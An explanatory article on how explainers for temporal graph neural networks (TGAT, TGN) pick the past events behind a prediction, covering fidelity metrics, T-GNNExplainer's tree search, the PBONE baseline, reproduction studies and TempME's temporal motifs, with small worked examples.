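# Explaining temporal graph neural networks by the past events behind a prediction

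## Temporal graphs, their models, and what counts as an explanation

A temporal graph is a set of time-stamped interactions between nodes, which can be people, web pages, bank accounts or computer processes. A temporal graph neural network (TGNN) takes such a graph as input and makes a prediction from it, most often whether two given nodes will interact at a given moment. Proposed uses include recommendation, fraud detection and healthcare forecasting.

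Like most neural networks, a TGNN outputs a prediction without an explanation. An explainer is a separate procedure that tries to find a short list of past interactions that account for one particular prediction. *Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework* (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first explainer built for TGNNs and defined the task as finding a subset of earlier events that lead to the model's prediction. Such explanations are wanted for a practical reason. Computer audit logs and the runs of language-model agents also leave long time-stamped records, and when something goes wrong, someone has to work out which few entries matter. Whether a TGNN explanation can help with this depends on what the explanation establishes, and researchers have used the same terms for different things.

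### A stream of events

An event (u, v, t, x) is one interaction between node u and node v at time t, where x is a vector of features describing the interaction. A temporal graph is a set of nodes and a time-ordered stream of such events. In a dataset common in this literature, the nodes are Wikipedia users and pages, an event is one edit, and x encodes the edit. The dataset has roughly 9,300 nodes and 160,000 events.

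The older way to represent a changing graph is to cut time into intervals, such as days, and draw one ordinary graph, called a snapshot, for each. Suppose a user edits a page at nine in the morning and again at five, and a second user edits it in between. The snapshot for that day links both users to the page, but it doesn't show who came first or, unless someone adds counts to the links, that the first user came back. Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs*, consider snapshots unsuitable for settings like social networks, where a link can appear at any time. One can build snapshots from a stream but can't recover the stream from snapshots. Snapshot models remain in use and have their own explainers and benchmarks, for instance in *Evaluating Explainability Techniques on Discrete-Time Graph Neural Networks*. *GRExplainer*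 (2025) is an attempt to cover both kinds of model with one method. Everything below concerns streams.

### One prediction in TGAT

Most TGNN explainers are tested on two models. *Inductive Representation Learning on Temporal Graphs* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simpler one, TGAT (temporal graph attention). Suppose TGAT has to score the target event "user u edits page v at time t".

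The model begins by collecting events that involved u before t. A busy node may have thousands, so the model samples. Rossi and colleagues list TGAT as using 20 neighbours per node, drawn uniformly at random from the past. (Xu and colleagues also describe a version that favours recent events.) For each sampled event, which happened at some time tᵢ, the model computes the gap Δ = t − tᵢ and turns that single number into a vector:

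Φ(Δ) = √(1/d) · [cos ω₁Δ, sin ω₁Δ, cos ω₂Δ, sin ω₂Δ, …]

with d frequencies ω that the model learns in training. The reason for this odd-looking choice is that the inner product of two such vectors, Φ(t₁) and Φ(t₂), equals the average of cos ωₖ(t₁ − t₂) over the frequencies. It depends only on how far apart the two times are. The model can therefore learn what "two hours ago" means without regard to the calendar date.

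Next comes attention, a weighted average whose weights the model computes from the data. Each sampled event gets a row of numbers: the current representation of the neighbour, the event's features and Φ(Δ). Node u gets a row too, with Φ(0). Learned matrices turn u's row into a query q, and each neighbour's row into a key kᵢ and a value gᵢ. The weight of event i is

αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

and the weighted sum Σ αᵢgᵢ summarises u's past. A small feed-forward network combines that sum with u's own features and outputs u's embedding, a vector that stands for u at time t.

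The steps above make up one layer. With two layers, the first layer computes the neighbour's representation in the row above from the neighbour's own events before tᵢ, so the prediction can depend on events two steps away in the graph. The model computes v's embedding in the same way. In Rossi and colleagues' set-up, another small network joins the two embeddings into one vector and returns the logit, a raw score that is above zero when the model predicts that the event will occur. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a logit z, converts the logit into a probability.

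Changing the input and running the model again is a better test of what an event did for the prediction than reading its attention weight αᵢ. The weights can look like an explanation because there is one per event and they sum to one. Xu and colleagues plotted them and found that older events received less attention on all three of their datasets. But a weight is only a coefficient inside one layer, and an event with a large weight may have a value vector that hardly changes the final score. Deleting the event also increases the remaining weights, since they must still sum to one, so a near-duplicate may take over its role entirely.

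### What memory adds in TGN

TGN (temporal graph network), the model of Rossi and colleagues, keeps a memory vector for every node, which starts at zero. When nodes u and v interact, the model forms a message for each of them from both nodes' memories just before the event, the time elapsed and the event's features. A recurrent unit, a standard network component for processing sequences, then computes each node's new memory from its old memory and its message. To make a prediction, TGN uses the same kind of attention as TGAT but adds each node's memory to its features, so TGN without the memory is TGAT.

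When predicting future edges in the Wikipedia data, TGN used a single attention layer over the ten most recent neighbours and reached an average precision of 98.46%, compared with 95.34% for TGAT. Switching off the memory lowered its average precision by nearly 4%. Rossi and colleagues explain that one layer is enough because a neighbour's memory already contains traces of events further away.

The memory helps TGN make predictions but makes them harder to explain. An edit from two years ago can affect today's logit through the memory even if it is not among the ten sampled neighbours, and an explainer that searches only those neighbours will never include it in an explanation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking*, object that earlier explainers hold the memory fixed while they vary the events. The memory can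 also be out of date during training, because TGN processes events in batches (200 at a time in the original experiments) and every prediction in a batch uses the memory left by previous batches. TGN therefore scores the last event in a batch using a memory that lacks the events just before it.

### The explanation problem

Let C be the set of candidate events, those near enough to the target in the graph and in time to be worth considering. Mitani and Sasaki (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Network via Quantum-Inspired Evolutionary Algorithm*, take the ten closest events of each node over two hops, which gives at most 220 candidates. Write f(S) for the logit of the target event when the model has only the events in S to go on. The explanation problem is then:

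choose S ⊆ C with at most K events so that f(S) is as close as possible to f(C).

K is the budget, set by how many events a person is willing to read. With 220 candidates and K = 10, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ sets of exactly ten events. That is too many to check them all, and explainers differ mostly in how they search.

"As close as possible" can be defined in more than one way. *TempME* (Chen and Ying, 2023) looks for the set S that shares the most information with the model's yes-or-no answer. This amounts to minimising −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer when it has only S as input. The best S under this objective is therefore the one that makes p as high as possible, even if p ends up far from the original probability. This difference matters again in the definition of fidelity.

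The notation f(S) also does not specify what it means for an event to be absent. The simplest option is to delete the event. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) compares deletion, which can split the graph into disconnected pieces, with replacing the event by an average event, which keeps the pieces connected. In a model that uses the ten most recent neighbours, deleting one event also brings in an eleventh unless the implementation prevents it. The score then reflects both a removal and an addition.

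Explanations come in two kinds, factual and counterfactual. A factual explanation is a small set of events that is sufficient to preserve the prediction when all other events are removed. A counterfactual explanation is a small set of events whose removal flips the prediction, which this literature calls a necessary set. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) divides all graph explainers into these two kinds.

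A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Take four past events a, b, c and d, and let the logit of the target event be

f(S) = −1 + 3·[a or b in S] + 0.4·[c in S] − 0.4·[d in S]

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. With no history at all the logit is −1, and the model answers "will not occur". Event a adds 3, and so does b, but the two together add only 3: they are redundant, like two edits by the same user to the same page an hour apart. Event c speaks weakly for the target and d weakly against it. On the full history the logit is −1 + 3 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.0.

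If we keep only a, the logit is −1 + 3 = 2.0, the same as the original value. Keeping only b also gives 2.0. So {a} and {b} are both perfect factual explanations with a single event each. The factual explanation is therefore not unique, and an explainer that returns {a} gives no reason to think b was unimportant. Removing either event alone leaves the logit at 2.0, because the other is still there. Removing both lowers it to −1.0 and flips the answer, so the counterfactual explanation is {a, b}. Calling this a necessary set is a little loose, because neither event is necessary on its own, and the prediction requires only that at least one of them be present.

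Removing a set R of events flips the answer exactly when the remaining events are not sufficient. So in any model where extra events never undo a sufficient set, as here, R must contain at least one event from every sufficient set. The smallest set that does this for {a} and {b} is {a, b}. The more redundant the history is, the shorter the factual explanations can be and the longer the counterfactual ones must be. Sometimes no counterfactual exists. If only c and d had happened, the model would answer "no" with a logit of −1.0, and no deletion would bring it above zero, so changing the answer would require adding an event.

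Papers tend to require a "minimal" set, which can mean two things. A sufficient set is minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient, and it is smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer events. The two coincide in the four-event example, but they differ for a model that outputs "yes" given event p alone, or given q and r together. The set {q, r} is minimal, because neither event suffices without the other, but {p} is smaller. A procedure that starts from all three events and removes events as long as the output stays "yes" may remove p first and then stop at {q, r}. Showing that a set is smallest requires ruling out every smaller set, which is infeasible at realistic sizes.

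Either form of explanation is about the model. If {a} preserves the logit, then a was enough for this network to output this score. This does not show that a caused the user to make the edit.

### Why explainers for static graphs do not carry over directly

Well-known explainers for static graphs existed before TGNN explainers appeared. GNNExplainer learns a separate mask for each prediction, with one number between 0 and 1 for every edge, that switches off as many edges as possible while preserving the prediction. PGExplainer trains a small network once, over many predictions, to output such edge weights directly. SubgraphX runs a tree search over connected subgraphs and scores each with an approximation to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. Kakkad and colleagues classify all three as perturbation-based because they change the input and observe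 how the output changes.

The idea carries over to temporal graphs, but with different details, partly because events repeat. A static method assigns one weight to the link between a user and a page. In a stream of events, that link may stand for forty edits, only two of which matter, and Chen and Ying note that duplicate events can even share a timestamp. A temporal method therefore has to weight individual events.

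Which past events can affect a prediction also depends on their order and on the model's architecture. Suppose u interacts with w at time 5, w interacts with z at time 8, and the target event involves u at time 10. In a static graph, information from z can reach u along the path z–w–u. In TGAT it can't, because TGAT represents w as it was at time 5, before w interacted with z. A static search could return the connected set {z–w, w–u} even though the z–w event cannot affect the score by that route. TGN's embedding instead uses w's memory as it stands at time 10, which may well reflect the event with z.

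An event's influence also depends on its age. Because Φ(Δ) enters every attention weight, the same edit may strongly affect the prediction for a target one hour later and barely affect the prediction for a target one month later. An explainer therefore can't learn a fixed importance for each event once and reuse it. For this reason, *Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference*, a recent method, includes time decay in its explanation score.

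The evidence on how much these mismatches matter in practice is mixed. Mitani and Sasaki ran PGExplainer on TGAT and TGN with the Wikipedia data and a similar dataset from Reddit, and it scored below a random baseline in all eight comparisons, factual and counterfactual. The baseline is stronger than it sounds, though, because it uses the model to evaluate the sets of events it draws, whereas PGExplainer only adds events in order of estimated importance. PGExplainer does somewhat better in *ST-TGExplainer* (2026), which uses another TGNN, GraphMixer. For correctly predicted Wikipedia events, it scores 0.67 on how well the chosen events preserve the prediction, against 0.61 for the purpose-built explainer of Xia and colleagues. It seems fair, then, to say that PGExplainer does not carry over directly to TGNNs, but too strong to say that it does not carry over at all.

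### Fidelity, sparsity and the area under their curve

Those scores are fidelity scores. Fidelity compares the model's output on the chosen events with its output on the full history, and there are several ways to do it. A common signed definition for factual explanations is

Fid(S) = f(S) − f(C) if the model's original answer is "will occur", and f(C) − f(S) if it is "will not occur".

Some authors use probabilities in place of logits. The sign is arranged so that a set scores badly when it weakens the original answer, which is sensible. But nothing stops the score at zero. Here is the four-event example, with the signed definition next to the plain distance |f(S) − f(C)|:

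| Events kept | Logit | Signed fidelity | Distance from 2.0 | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| b | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| a, c | 2.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | yes |
| a, d | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | yes |
| c | −0.6 | −2.6 | 2.6 | no |
| c, d | −1.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 | no |

Under the signed definition, {a, c} scores higher than {a}, even though it has an extra event and misstates the model's output, because it leaves out d, the one event that counted against the target. That may be acceptable to a reader who only wants the evidence for the prediction, but it systematically distorts an account of how the model used its history, because a search that maximises this score will learn to drop contrary evidence. Mitani and Sasaki build this preference into their problem statement, where the goal is to find the events that maximise the probability of an existing target. Their factual scores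 for TGAT on Wikipedia run from −0.102 for PGExplainer to 0.066 for their own method. Scores on both sides of zero are consistent with a signed difference, and on that reading the best method's events made the model more confident, on average, than the full history did.

Counterfactual explanations are usually measured by how much the model's output drops when the explanation is removed. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), a paper on static graphs, defines fidelity as the model's confidence on the full graph minus its confidence without the explanation. In logits, this is f(C) − f(C without S). In the example, removing one event at a time gives 0 for a, 0 for b, 0.4 for c and −0.4 for d. This ranks c first, although c belongs to neither of the factual explanations nor to the counterfactual one. The events that supported the prediction can be identified only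 by removing a and b together, which gives a drop of 3.0. Any explainer that scores events by deleting them one at a time will have this problem when events are redundant.

Sparsity measures the size of the explanation relative to the candidates, but papers define it in opposite ways. Mitani and Sasaki divide the number of events kept by the number of candidates, so a low value means a short explanation. The 2021 paper on static graphs uses the fraction of edges left out, so a high value means a short explanation. From here on, we use Mitani and Sasaki's definition, s = |S|/|C|, which gives {a} a sparsity of 0.25.

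Fidelity changes with the size of the set, so researchers plot one against the other and report the area under the fidelity-sparsity curve (AUFSC):

AUFSC = ∫ Fid(s) ds, from s = 0 to some upper limit,

where Fid(s) is the average fidelity of explanations of size s. In practice one computes it from a finite number of points. The area inherits whatever the chosen fidelity rewards. Imagine one explainer that preserves the logit exactly at every size, by returning {a}, then {a, b}, then {a, c, d}, then everything. Its signed fidelity is 0 throughout, and so is its area. Another returns {a}, {a, c}, {a, b, c} and then everything, with fidelities of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Joining the points from s = 0.25 to s = 1 with straight lines gives it an area of 0.2. The second explainer wins although the first one never misstated the output.

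A single AUFSC also can't cover both kinds of explanation, so *ST-TGExplainer* reports two, one for keeping only the chosen events and one for removing them. For the four existing methods in its table, on correctly predicted Wikipedia events, the areas are between 0.61 and 0.72 for keeping and between 0.01 and 0.04 for removing. Redundancy of the a-or-b sort would produce such a gap, because a few events are enough for the prediction, but removing them changes little when others can replace them. Explainers that search only for sufficient sets would also produce it, and the two causes can't be told apart from the averages.

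The upper limit of the integral also matters. *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck* (2024) stops at a sparsity of 0.3, which would allow sets of at most one event in the four-event example, while the 2026 paper on Shapley values integrates over the full range. The 2024 paper also replaces fidelity on the vertical axis, arguing that its range varies with the dataset and model. Instead, it measures how often the chosen events yield the same yes-or-no answer as the full history. This measure no longer rewards overshooting, but it gives {a}, {a, c} and {a, d} the same full score.

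## How T-GNNExplainer searches for a set of events

T-GNNExplainer, by Xia and colleagues, was the first TGNN explainer. Chen and Ying adopted its task setup for their own method. Despite its name, T-GNNExplainer is more like SubgraphX, which runs a tree search, than GNNExplainer, which learns a mask.

T-GNNExplainer has two parts. The explorer is a search procedure that tries out sets of events by running the TGNN on them. The navigator is a small neural network, trained beforehand, that estimates which events are worth trying. Either part could produce an explanation alone.

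### From all the candidates down to a few

According to *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026), which uses T-GNNExplainer as a comparison method, the search begins with a given number of the most recent neighbouring events and removes unimportant ones, one at a time, until the set has the target size. The search therefore starts from the whole candidate set C.

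The difficulty of the search depends largely on the number of candidates. With 25 candidates and a target size of five, there are 53,130 possible final sets, and a computer that scores a hundred sets per second could check them all in about nine minutes. Checking every set is infeasible in the earlier example, which has 220 candidates and a target size of ten. A shorter candidate list makes the search easier but leaves out more of the old events that can still affect a prediction through TGN's memory.

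If checking every set is too slow, a tree search can delete events one at a time and go back to try other deletions. It records which deletions it has tried and how well they turned out, and uses this record to choose where to go back to. Going back helps because an early deletion can look harmless and still be a mistake. A search that repeatedly deletes whichever remaining event changes the logit least, without ever going back, can't correct that mistake. In the earlier example with p, q and r, deleting p first leaves such a search stuck at {q, r}, although {p} alone would have been enough. To find {p}, it would have to return to the start and delete a different event.

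### What the navigator learns

The navigator takes a candidate event and the target event, and outputs a number that estimates how much the candidate matters for the prediction about the target. *Feature-induced Information Flow* describes it as a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network). *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck* calls the relationships it learns "inductive", meaning that they carry over to pairs outside its training data. Training happens once, over many target events, and each new explanation reuses the trained navigator.

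This is close to the idea behind PGExplainer, whose training procedure shows how a network can learn such scores without labels for the important events. PGExplainer's network outputs a weight for every edge. Training draws random masks in which edges with high weights are more likely to survive, runs the model on the masked graph, and adjusts the network so that the masked prediction matches the original while few edges remain. After enough examples, the network tends to give high weights to the kinds of edges the model relies on.

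Keeping only the navigator's top-ranked candidates isn't enough, because the navigator scores candidates one at a time and those scores can't express redundancy. In the four-event example, the navigator gives nearly the same score to the redundant events a and b, so they usually rank next to each other. A two-event explanation then contains the same evidence twice if both rank at the top, and a one-event explanation contains neither if both rank below c. No choice of scores fixes this, because whether b is worth including depends on whether a is already in the set. The explorer accounts for this by running the TGNN on whole sets.

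The navigator narrows down the deletions to try during the search. SubgraphX also needs some ordering, but it can use a fixed one. The version in DGL, a software library for graph neural networks, deletes graph nodes and by default considers them in order of how many connections they have. T-GNNExplainer instead uses learned scores, which can differ from one target event to the next.

### One iteration of the tree search

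Monte Carlo tree search is a method for choosing a sequence of moves when there are too many sequences to check them all. It became well known through programs that play board games. In T-GNNExplainer, each move deletes one event.

Each node of the search tree stands for a set of events that are still present. The temporal graph has nodes of its own, so "position" will mean a node of the search tree from here on. The root position is C. Deleting an event leads from one position to the next, and a path ends when the set reaches the target size. (The same kind of tree can serve a search for counterfactuals: in *CoDy* (2024), each position is one way of changing the input graph.)

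One iteration has four steps in the standard form of the algorithm.

1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move down the tree, choosing at each position the deletion that currently looks best, until reaching a position with deletions that the search has not tried yet.
2. **Expansion.** Try one of those deletions and add the resulting position to the tree. With a navigator, the natural choice is the event with the lowest score.
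3. **Simulation.** Keep deleting events until the set reaches the target size, then run the TGNN on what remains. The reward measures how good the resulting set is.
4. **Backpropagation.** Add the reward to the running total of every position on the path, and increase their visit counts by one. (The word has nothing to do with the training of neural networks here.)

In the selection step, "looks best" has to balance two aims. A deletion that has led to good sets deserves another visit, but one that the search has hardly tried may turn out to be better still. A common form of the rule is to choose the event e that maximises

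Q(S, e) + λ · √N(S) / (1 + n(S, e))

where S is the current set, n(S, e) is the number of earlier iterations that deleted e from S, N(S) is the sum of these counts over all events in S, and Q(S, e) is the average reward of those n(S, e) iterations. The second term shrinks as the search repeats the same deletion and grows while it tries others. The constant λ sets how much this term counts.

The search runs for a fixed number of iterations (DGL's default for SubgraphX is 20), and the explanation is the best-scoring set found within the size limit. Stopping early still gives an answer, and more iterations can raise the best score found but never lower it. However, the search doesn't show how far that score is from the best possible one. If the candidate list is short, an exhaustive check would find the best possible score.

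### A run on the four-event example

In the four-event example, the logit is −1 with no history. Including a, b or both adds 3 in total, c adds 0.4 and d subtracts 0.4, so the full history gives 2.0. The search in this example deletes events until only one is left, and the reward for a set S is −|f(S) − 2.0|, where f(S) is the logit given only the events in S. A set that gives the original logit gets 0, and any other set gets less.

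Suppose the navigator is imperfect and gives scores of 0.9 to c, 0.6 to a, 0.5 to b and 0.1 to d. Ranking c first is a plausible mistake, because deleting the events one at a time also puts c first.

The first four iterations each try one of the four possible deletions at the root, starting with the lowest-scoring event. Each iteration then uses the navigator to choose its remaining deletions.

| Iteration | Deleted, in order | Two events left | Logit | One event left | Logit | Reward |
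|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d, b, a | a, c | 2.4 | c | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| 2 | b, d, a | a, c | 2.4 | c | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| 3 | a, d, b | b, c | 2.4 | c | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| 4 | c, d, b | a, b | 2.0 | a | 2.0 | 0 |

The first three iterations all end at {c}, because the navigator gives c the highest score and the search therefore keeps it until last. The fourth iteration has to delete c, because the search has already tried the other three deletions. This iteration ends at {a} with the original logit.

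The search now uses the selection rule to choose a deletion. Each deletion at the root has one visit, so N = 4 and the second term is λ · 2/2 = λ for all of them. The choice therefore depends on the average rewards, which are 0 for deleting c and −2.6 for each of the others. The fifth iteration deletes c first, again finishes at {a}, and again gets a reward of 0.

In the sixth iteration, N = 5 and the deletion of c has two visits. With λ = 1, its total is 0 + √5/3 ≈ 0.75, compared with −2.6 + √5/2 ≈ −1.48 for the others, so the search stays on that branch. With λ = 10, the total is about 7.5 for the deletion of c and 8.6 for the others, so the search returns to the other branches. The switch happens at a λ of about 7. This value applies only to this example, because the effect of λ depends on the size of the rewards, and an average reward can be much larger in logits than in probabilities.

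The search recovered from a misleading navigator in a few iterations because, with only four candidates, it had enough iterations to try every first deletion. With 25 candidates and a path of 20 deletions, it can follow only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and a bad navigator may keep it from reaching the good sets for the whole run.

The search can also spend much of its effort on sets it has already reached. Iterations 1 and 2 both reached {a, c}, by deleting the other two events in different orders. In the four-event example, a tree that treats each order of deletions as a separate path has 41 positions, down to single events, but these contain only 15 different sets. Storing the logit of each scored set avoids running the model on it again.

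### How the reward changes the answer

The choice of reward has caused no problems so far. Suppose we want at most two events and choose the highest-scoring set among the single events and pairs that the search has visited. With the distance reward, {a} and {a, b} both score 0 and {a, c} scores −0.4, so the answer is {a} if the smaller set wins ties.

If the reward is signed fidelity, {a} (logit 2.0) still scores 0, but {a, c} (logit 2.4) scores +0.4 because it leaves out d, so the search returns {a, c}.

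Log-probability also ranks {a, c} above {a}. The model's probability for its original answer is 0.917 with {a, c} and 0.881 with {a}, so the logarithms are −0.087 and −0.127. Subtracting a penalty for each event in the set would help, but under signed fidelity {a} ranks first only if the penalty exceeds 0.4 per event, and nobody knows the right penalty for a real model in advance. Under the distance reward, any positive penalty breaks the tie between {a} and {a, b}.

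The reward affects where the search goes as well as which set it picks. With the values in the middle columns of the table and a search that stops at two events, the distance reward is −0.4 for each of the first three iterations and 0 for the fourth, so the best first move is to delete c. With the same navigator and model, signed fidelity is +0.4 for each of the first three iterations and 0 for the fourth, so deleting c is the worst first move.

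A smaller problem is that a search with a fixed target size of two events never visits {a}. Under the distance reward it returns {a, b}, and a reader may conclude that both events were needed. To avoid this, one can run the search down to a single event and compare the best sets of each size.

The distance reward fits T-GNNExplainer's stated purpose better. *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks* describes the method as looking for a subgraph whose prediction is as similar as possible to the base model's. An implementation that scores sets of events by signed fidelity or log-probability solves a slightly different problem, and the difference is largest where the history contains strong evidence against the prediction.

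### The original experiments and the PBONE baseline

Xia and colleagues tested T-GNNExplainer on TGAT and TGN, using the Wikipedia and Reddit datasets and two synthetic ones. They compared it with three baselines, some adapted from explainers for static graphs and some they designed themselves, and reported that it improved AUFSC by up to about 50%.

"Up to" means that 50% is the most favourable comparison. The percentage also doesn't show the absolute gain, since an increase in the area under the fidelity curve from 0.02 to 0.03 and one from 2 to 3 are both 50%. If fidelity is signed, the baseline's area can be zero or negative, which makes the percentage meaningless. The same paper also proposed the AUFSC metric, so independent tests are more valuable here than they would be for a long-established benchmark, though this is no reason to distrust the result.

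The synthetic datasets are useful because the rule that generated their events is known, so an explainer that recovers the influential events has found something real. If it fails, the reason is less clear. The TGNN may not have learned the rule, in which case a correct explanation of the model's behavior would differ from the rule.

PBONE, one of the baselines, is a simple method that deletes one candidate event at a time, records how much the model's output changes, and ranks the candidates by that change. With 25 candidates, this takes 26 runs of the model, including one on the full history, and the same ranking provides explanations of every size. A tree search with a hundred iterations that reuses no stored scores needs at least a hundred runs to score its final sets, and many more if it also scores the sets along the way.

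In the four-event example, the redundancy of a and b misleads PBONE as it would any one-at-a-time method. Its order is c, then a and b in either order, then d. As a one-event explanation, PBONE returns {c}, with a signed fidelity of −2.6. But look at the larger sizes:

| Events kept | PBONE's set | Signed fidelity | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | −2.6 | 0 |
| 2 | c, a | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | c, a, b | 0.4 | 0.4 |
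| 4 | all | 0 | 0 |

With two or more events, PBONE does as well as any search could. Its area from s = 0.25 to s = 1 is −0.125, compared with 0.2 for the best possible explainer, and the whole difference arises between one event and two.

There is a more general reason to expect PBONE to do well. Suppose that the events contribute independently, so that

f(S) = b + Σ wₑ, summed over the events e in S.

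Deleting event e from the full history then changes the logit by exactly wₑ, so PBONE measures every contribution without error. If the model predicted "will occur", PBONE returns the K events with the largest wₑ, and if it predicted "will not occur", the K events with the smallest. In both cases these events form the set of size K with the highest signed fidelity, so a tree search can at best find a set that scores equally well.

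Under the distance measure, the problem is much harder, even if events contribute independently. The goal is to leave out events whose contributions sum as close to zero as possible. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, for which no fast general method is known. Keeping the K events with the largest contributions can work poorly because their sum overshoots the full prediction. How much a tree search gains over PBONE therefore depends on how strongly events interact in the model and on how explanations are scored. The two methods would be hard to tell apart on a benchmark with signed fidelity, long explanations and few redundant events.

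### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Two teams repeated the work of Xia and colleagues and published their findings in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Both sets of findings support the main result but give different impressions of how large the advantage is.

Hamar, Krastev and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*, are the more favourable of the two. They confirm that T-GNNExplainer outperforms the other baselines on nearly all datasets and metrics. They also report that it can find an exact influential event set. This is good evidence that the search can succeed completely, but a user can't infer from it how often the search will do so on a new prediction.

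They then propose a different type of navigator and compare the effects of several. Their findings suggest that the navigator helps steer the search towards useful sets. This fits the roles described above, where the TGNN gives each set its final score and the navigator affects only which sets get scored. They also measure how runtime trades off against fidelity as two settings of the method vary. A comparison of explainers at a single setting leaves out this trade-off, and a slower search can look better simply because it has scored more sets.

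Ghasemi, Isaicu and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework"*, used the original model specifications, hyperparameters and code, with minor adjustments to the code. They added one new dataset, MOOC, which records what students do in online courses. T-GNNExplainer performed best on only some metrics, and every result was less pronounced than in the original paper. They still conclude that the original findings broadly hold.

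The effects shrank even with the original code and settings, which is a little worrying. Ghasemi and colleagues note that high performance requires precise dataset specifications, so differences in data preparation may explain part of the drop. Adjustments to the code or chance differences between trained models may also contribute. Reusing the code also limits what a successful reproduction can establish, so a fresh implementation would be a stronger test. If the original implementation lets in an eleventh neighbour when an event is deleted, for instance, a rerun would do the same.

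Ghasemi and colleagues also found that T-GNNExplainer's performance varies across TGNNs. This is somewhat expected from the architectures. TGAT and TGN select neighbours differently, and TGN also has a memory, so deleting the same event may affect the two models differently. A result on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same data.

They also found that simpler, less computationally demanding methods, including PBONE, could offer competitive results. The two reproductions differ most in emphasis here, but they don't strictly contradict each other. A method can lead in nearly every comparison, as Hamar and colleagues report, and still lead by too little to justify its running time. This could happen if events contribute independently to the prediction, but neither team's main findings settle whether that is the right explanation. One could test it by measuring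 how often the effect of deleting two events together differs from the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. If such interactions are rare in a given application, PBONE is probably the sensible choice.

The reproductions support the ranking of the methods more strongly than the size of the gap between them. Someone choosing an explainer for a new dataset shouldn't expect a gain near 50%, and would do well to run PBONE first because it takes so little compute. If PBONE's short explanations fail to preserve the prediction, that is a sign of redundancy among the events, and a search over whole sets can help most in those cases.

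### Retraining and running time

*Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks* raises two objections to the amount of computation T-GNNExplainer requires. The paper proposes a competing method that predicts and explains with a single model, so its criticism may not be impartial, but both objections have some merit.

A temporal graph keeps growing, so its operators have to retrain the TGNN from time to time and then retrain the explainer to match. The navigator does need this retraining. The paper says the explorer does too, but the tree search described above has no learned parameters and starts afresh for every target event. With an outdated navigator, the search may waste iterations or miss a good set, as in the first three rows of the worked example. The score of any set it returns is still correct for the current model, because the rewards come from the current TGNN.

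The other objection, that Monte Carlo tree search is slow, is harder to answer. The navigator is trained once and reused for all later explanations, but the search has to run the TGNN many times for each one. Someone who wants to understand a single surprising prediction can wait, but for a system that has to explain thousands of predictions a day, the number of model runs per explanation may matter more than a small gain in fidelity.

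## How TempME and later methods learn to produce connected explanations

The tree search in T-GNNExplainer scores a set of events only by the TGNN's output, so it can return events that lie far apart in the graph and in time. Chen and Ying give an example in which two events share no node with the others and happen at quite different times. A reader has to guess how they fit together. TempME, which Chen and Ying presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, chooses among small connected patterns of events instead of single events. It also trains a network to choose them, so it doesn't need a new search for each explanation.

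### Temporal motifs

A temporal motif is a small connected pattern of events in a fixed time order. In a social network, for example, two people with a common friend often contact each other, which closes a triangle. Earlier studies of real networks found that such patterns influence which events come next, and Chen and Ying give this as a reason to build explanations from motifs.

TempME works backwards from the target event. Let u₀ be one of the target's two nodes and t₀ the time of the target. A retrospective temporal motif with n nodes, l events and duration δ is a sequence of events (u₁, v₁, t₁), …, (uₗ, vₗ, tₗ) that meets three conditions:

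- The events run backwards in time, t₀ > t₁ > … > tₗ, and t₀ − tₗ ≤ δ.
- The first event involves u₀, so u₁ = u₀.
- Together the events form a connected graph with n nodes.

Chen and Ying set δ large enough that it rarely matters, and recommend at most three nodes and three events.

Two motifs are of the same type if they have the same shape and the same order of events, regardless of the time between events. Each type has a short code that lists its events as pairs of digits, with nodes numbered in order of appearance. For example, 0101 is a repeated interaction, 0102 is one node interacting with two others, and 0112 is a chain. These are the only types with two events. Adding a third event (01, 02 or 12) to each gives nine more, for twelve types in all.

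### Sampling one motif

To collect motifs, TempME starts with the node set {u₀} and repeatedly draws a random event that touches the current set and is older than the last event it drew. It adds each event's nodes to the set until the set has n nodes, then accepts only events between those nodes.

Suppose the target event is a message from u to v at time 10, and the history contains seven events: w–z at 9.5, u–w at 9, w–z at 8, u–x at 7, u–w at 5, u–z at 4 and z–y at 3. The sampler starts from u and looks for a motif with three nodes and three events.

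| Step | Nodes so far | Events it can draw | Event drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | u–w (9), u–x (7), u–w (5), u–z (4) | u–w (9) |
| 2 | u, w | w–z (8), u–x (7), u–w (5), u–z (4) | w–z (8) |
| 3 | u, w, z | u–w (5), u–z (4) | u–z (4) |

In the last step, u–x and z–y are old enough but would add a fourth node. The result is a triangle with the code 011202. With uniform draws, the sampler finds this motif with probability 1/4 · 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/32. TempME repeats the procedure for both u and v. In most experiments, it drew 20 to 60 motifs per node, and up to 100 on Reddit.

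The strict time order also matches how TGAT reads a history. The last contact between u and w was at 9, so the sampler never reaches the w–z event at 9.5. TGAT can't use that event either, although TGN can through w's memory. In this respect, TempME fits TGAT better than it fits TGN.

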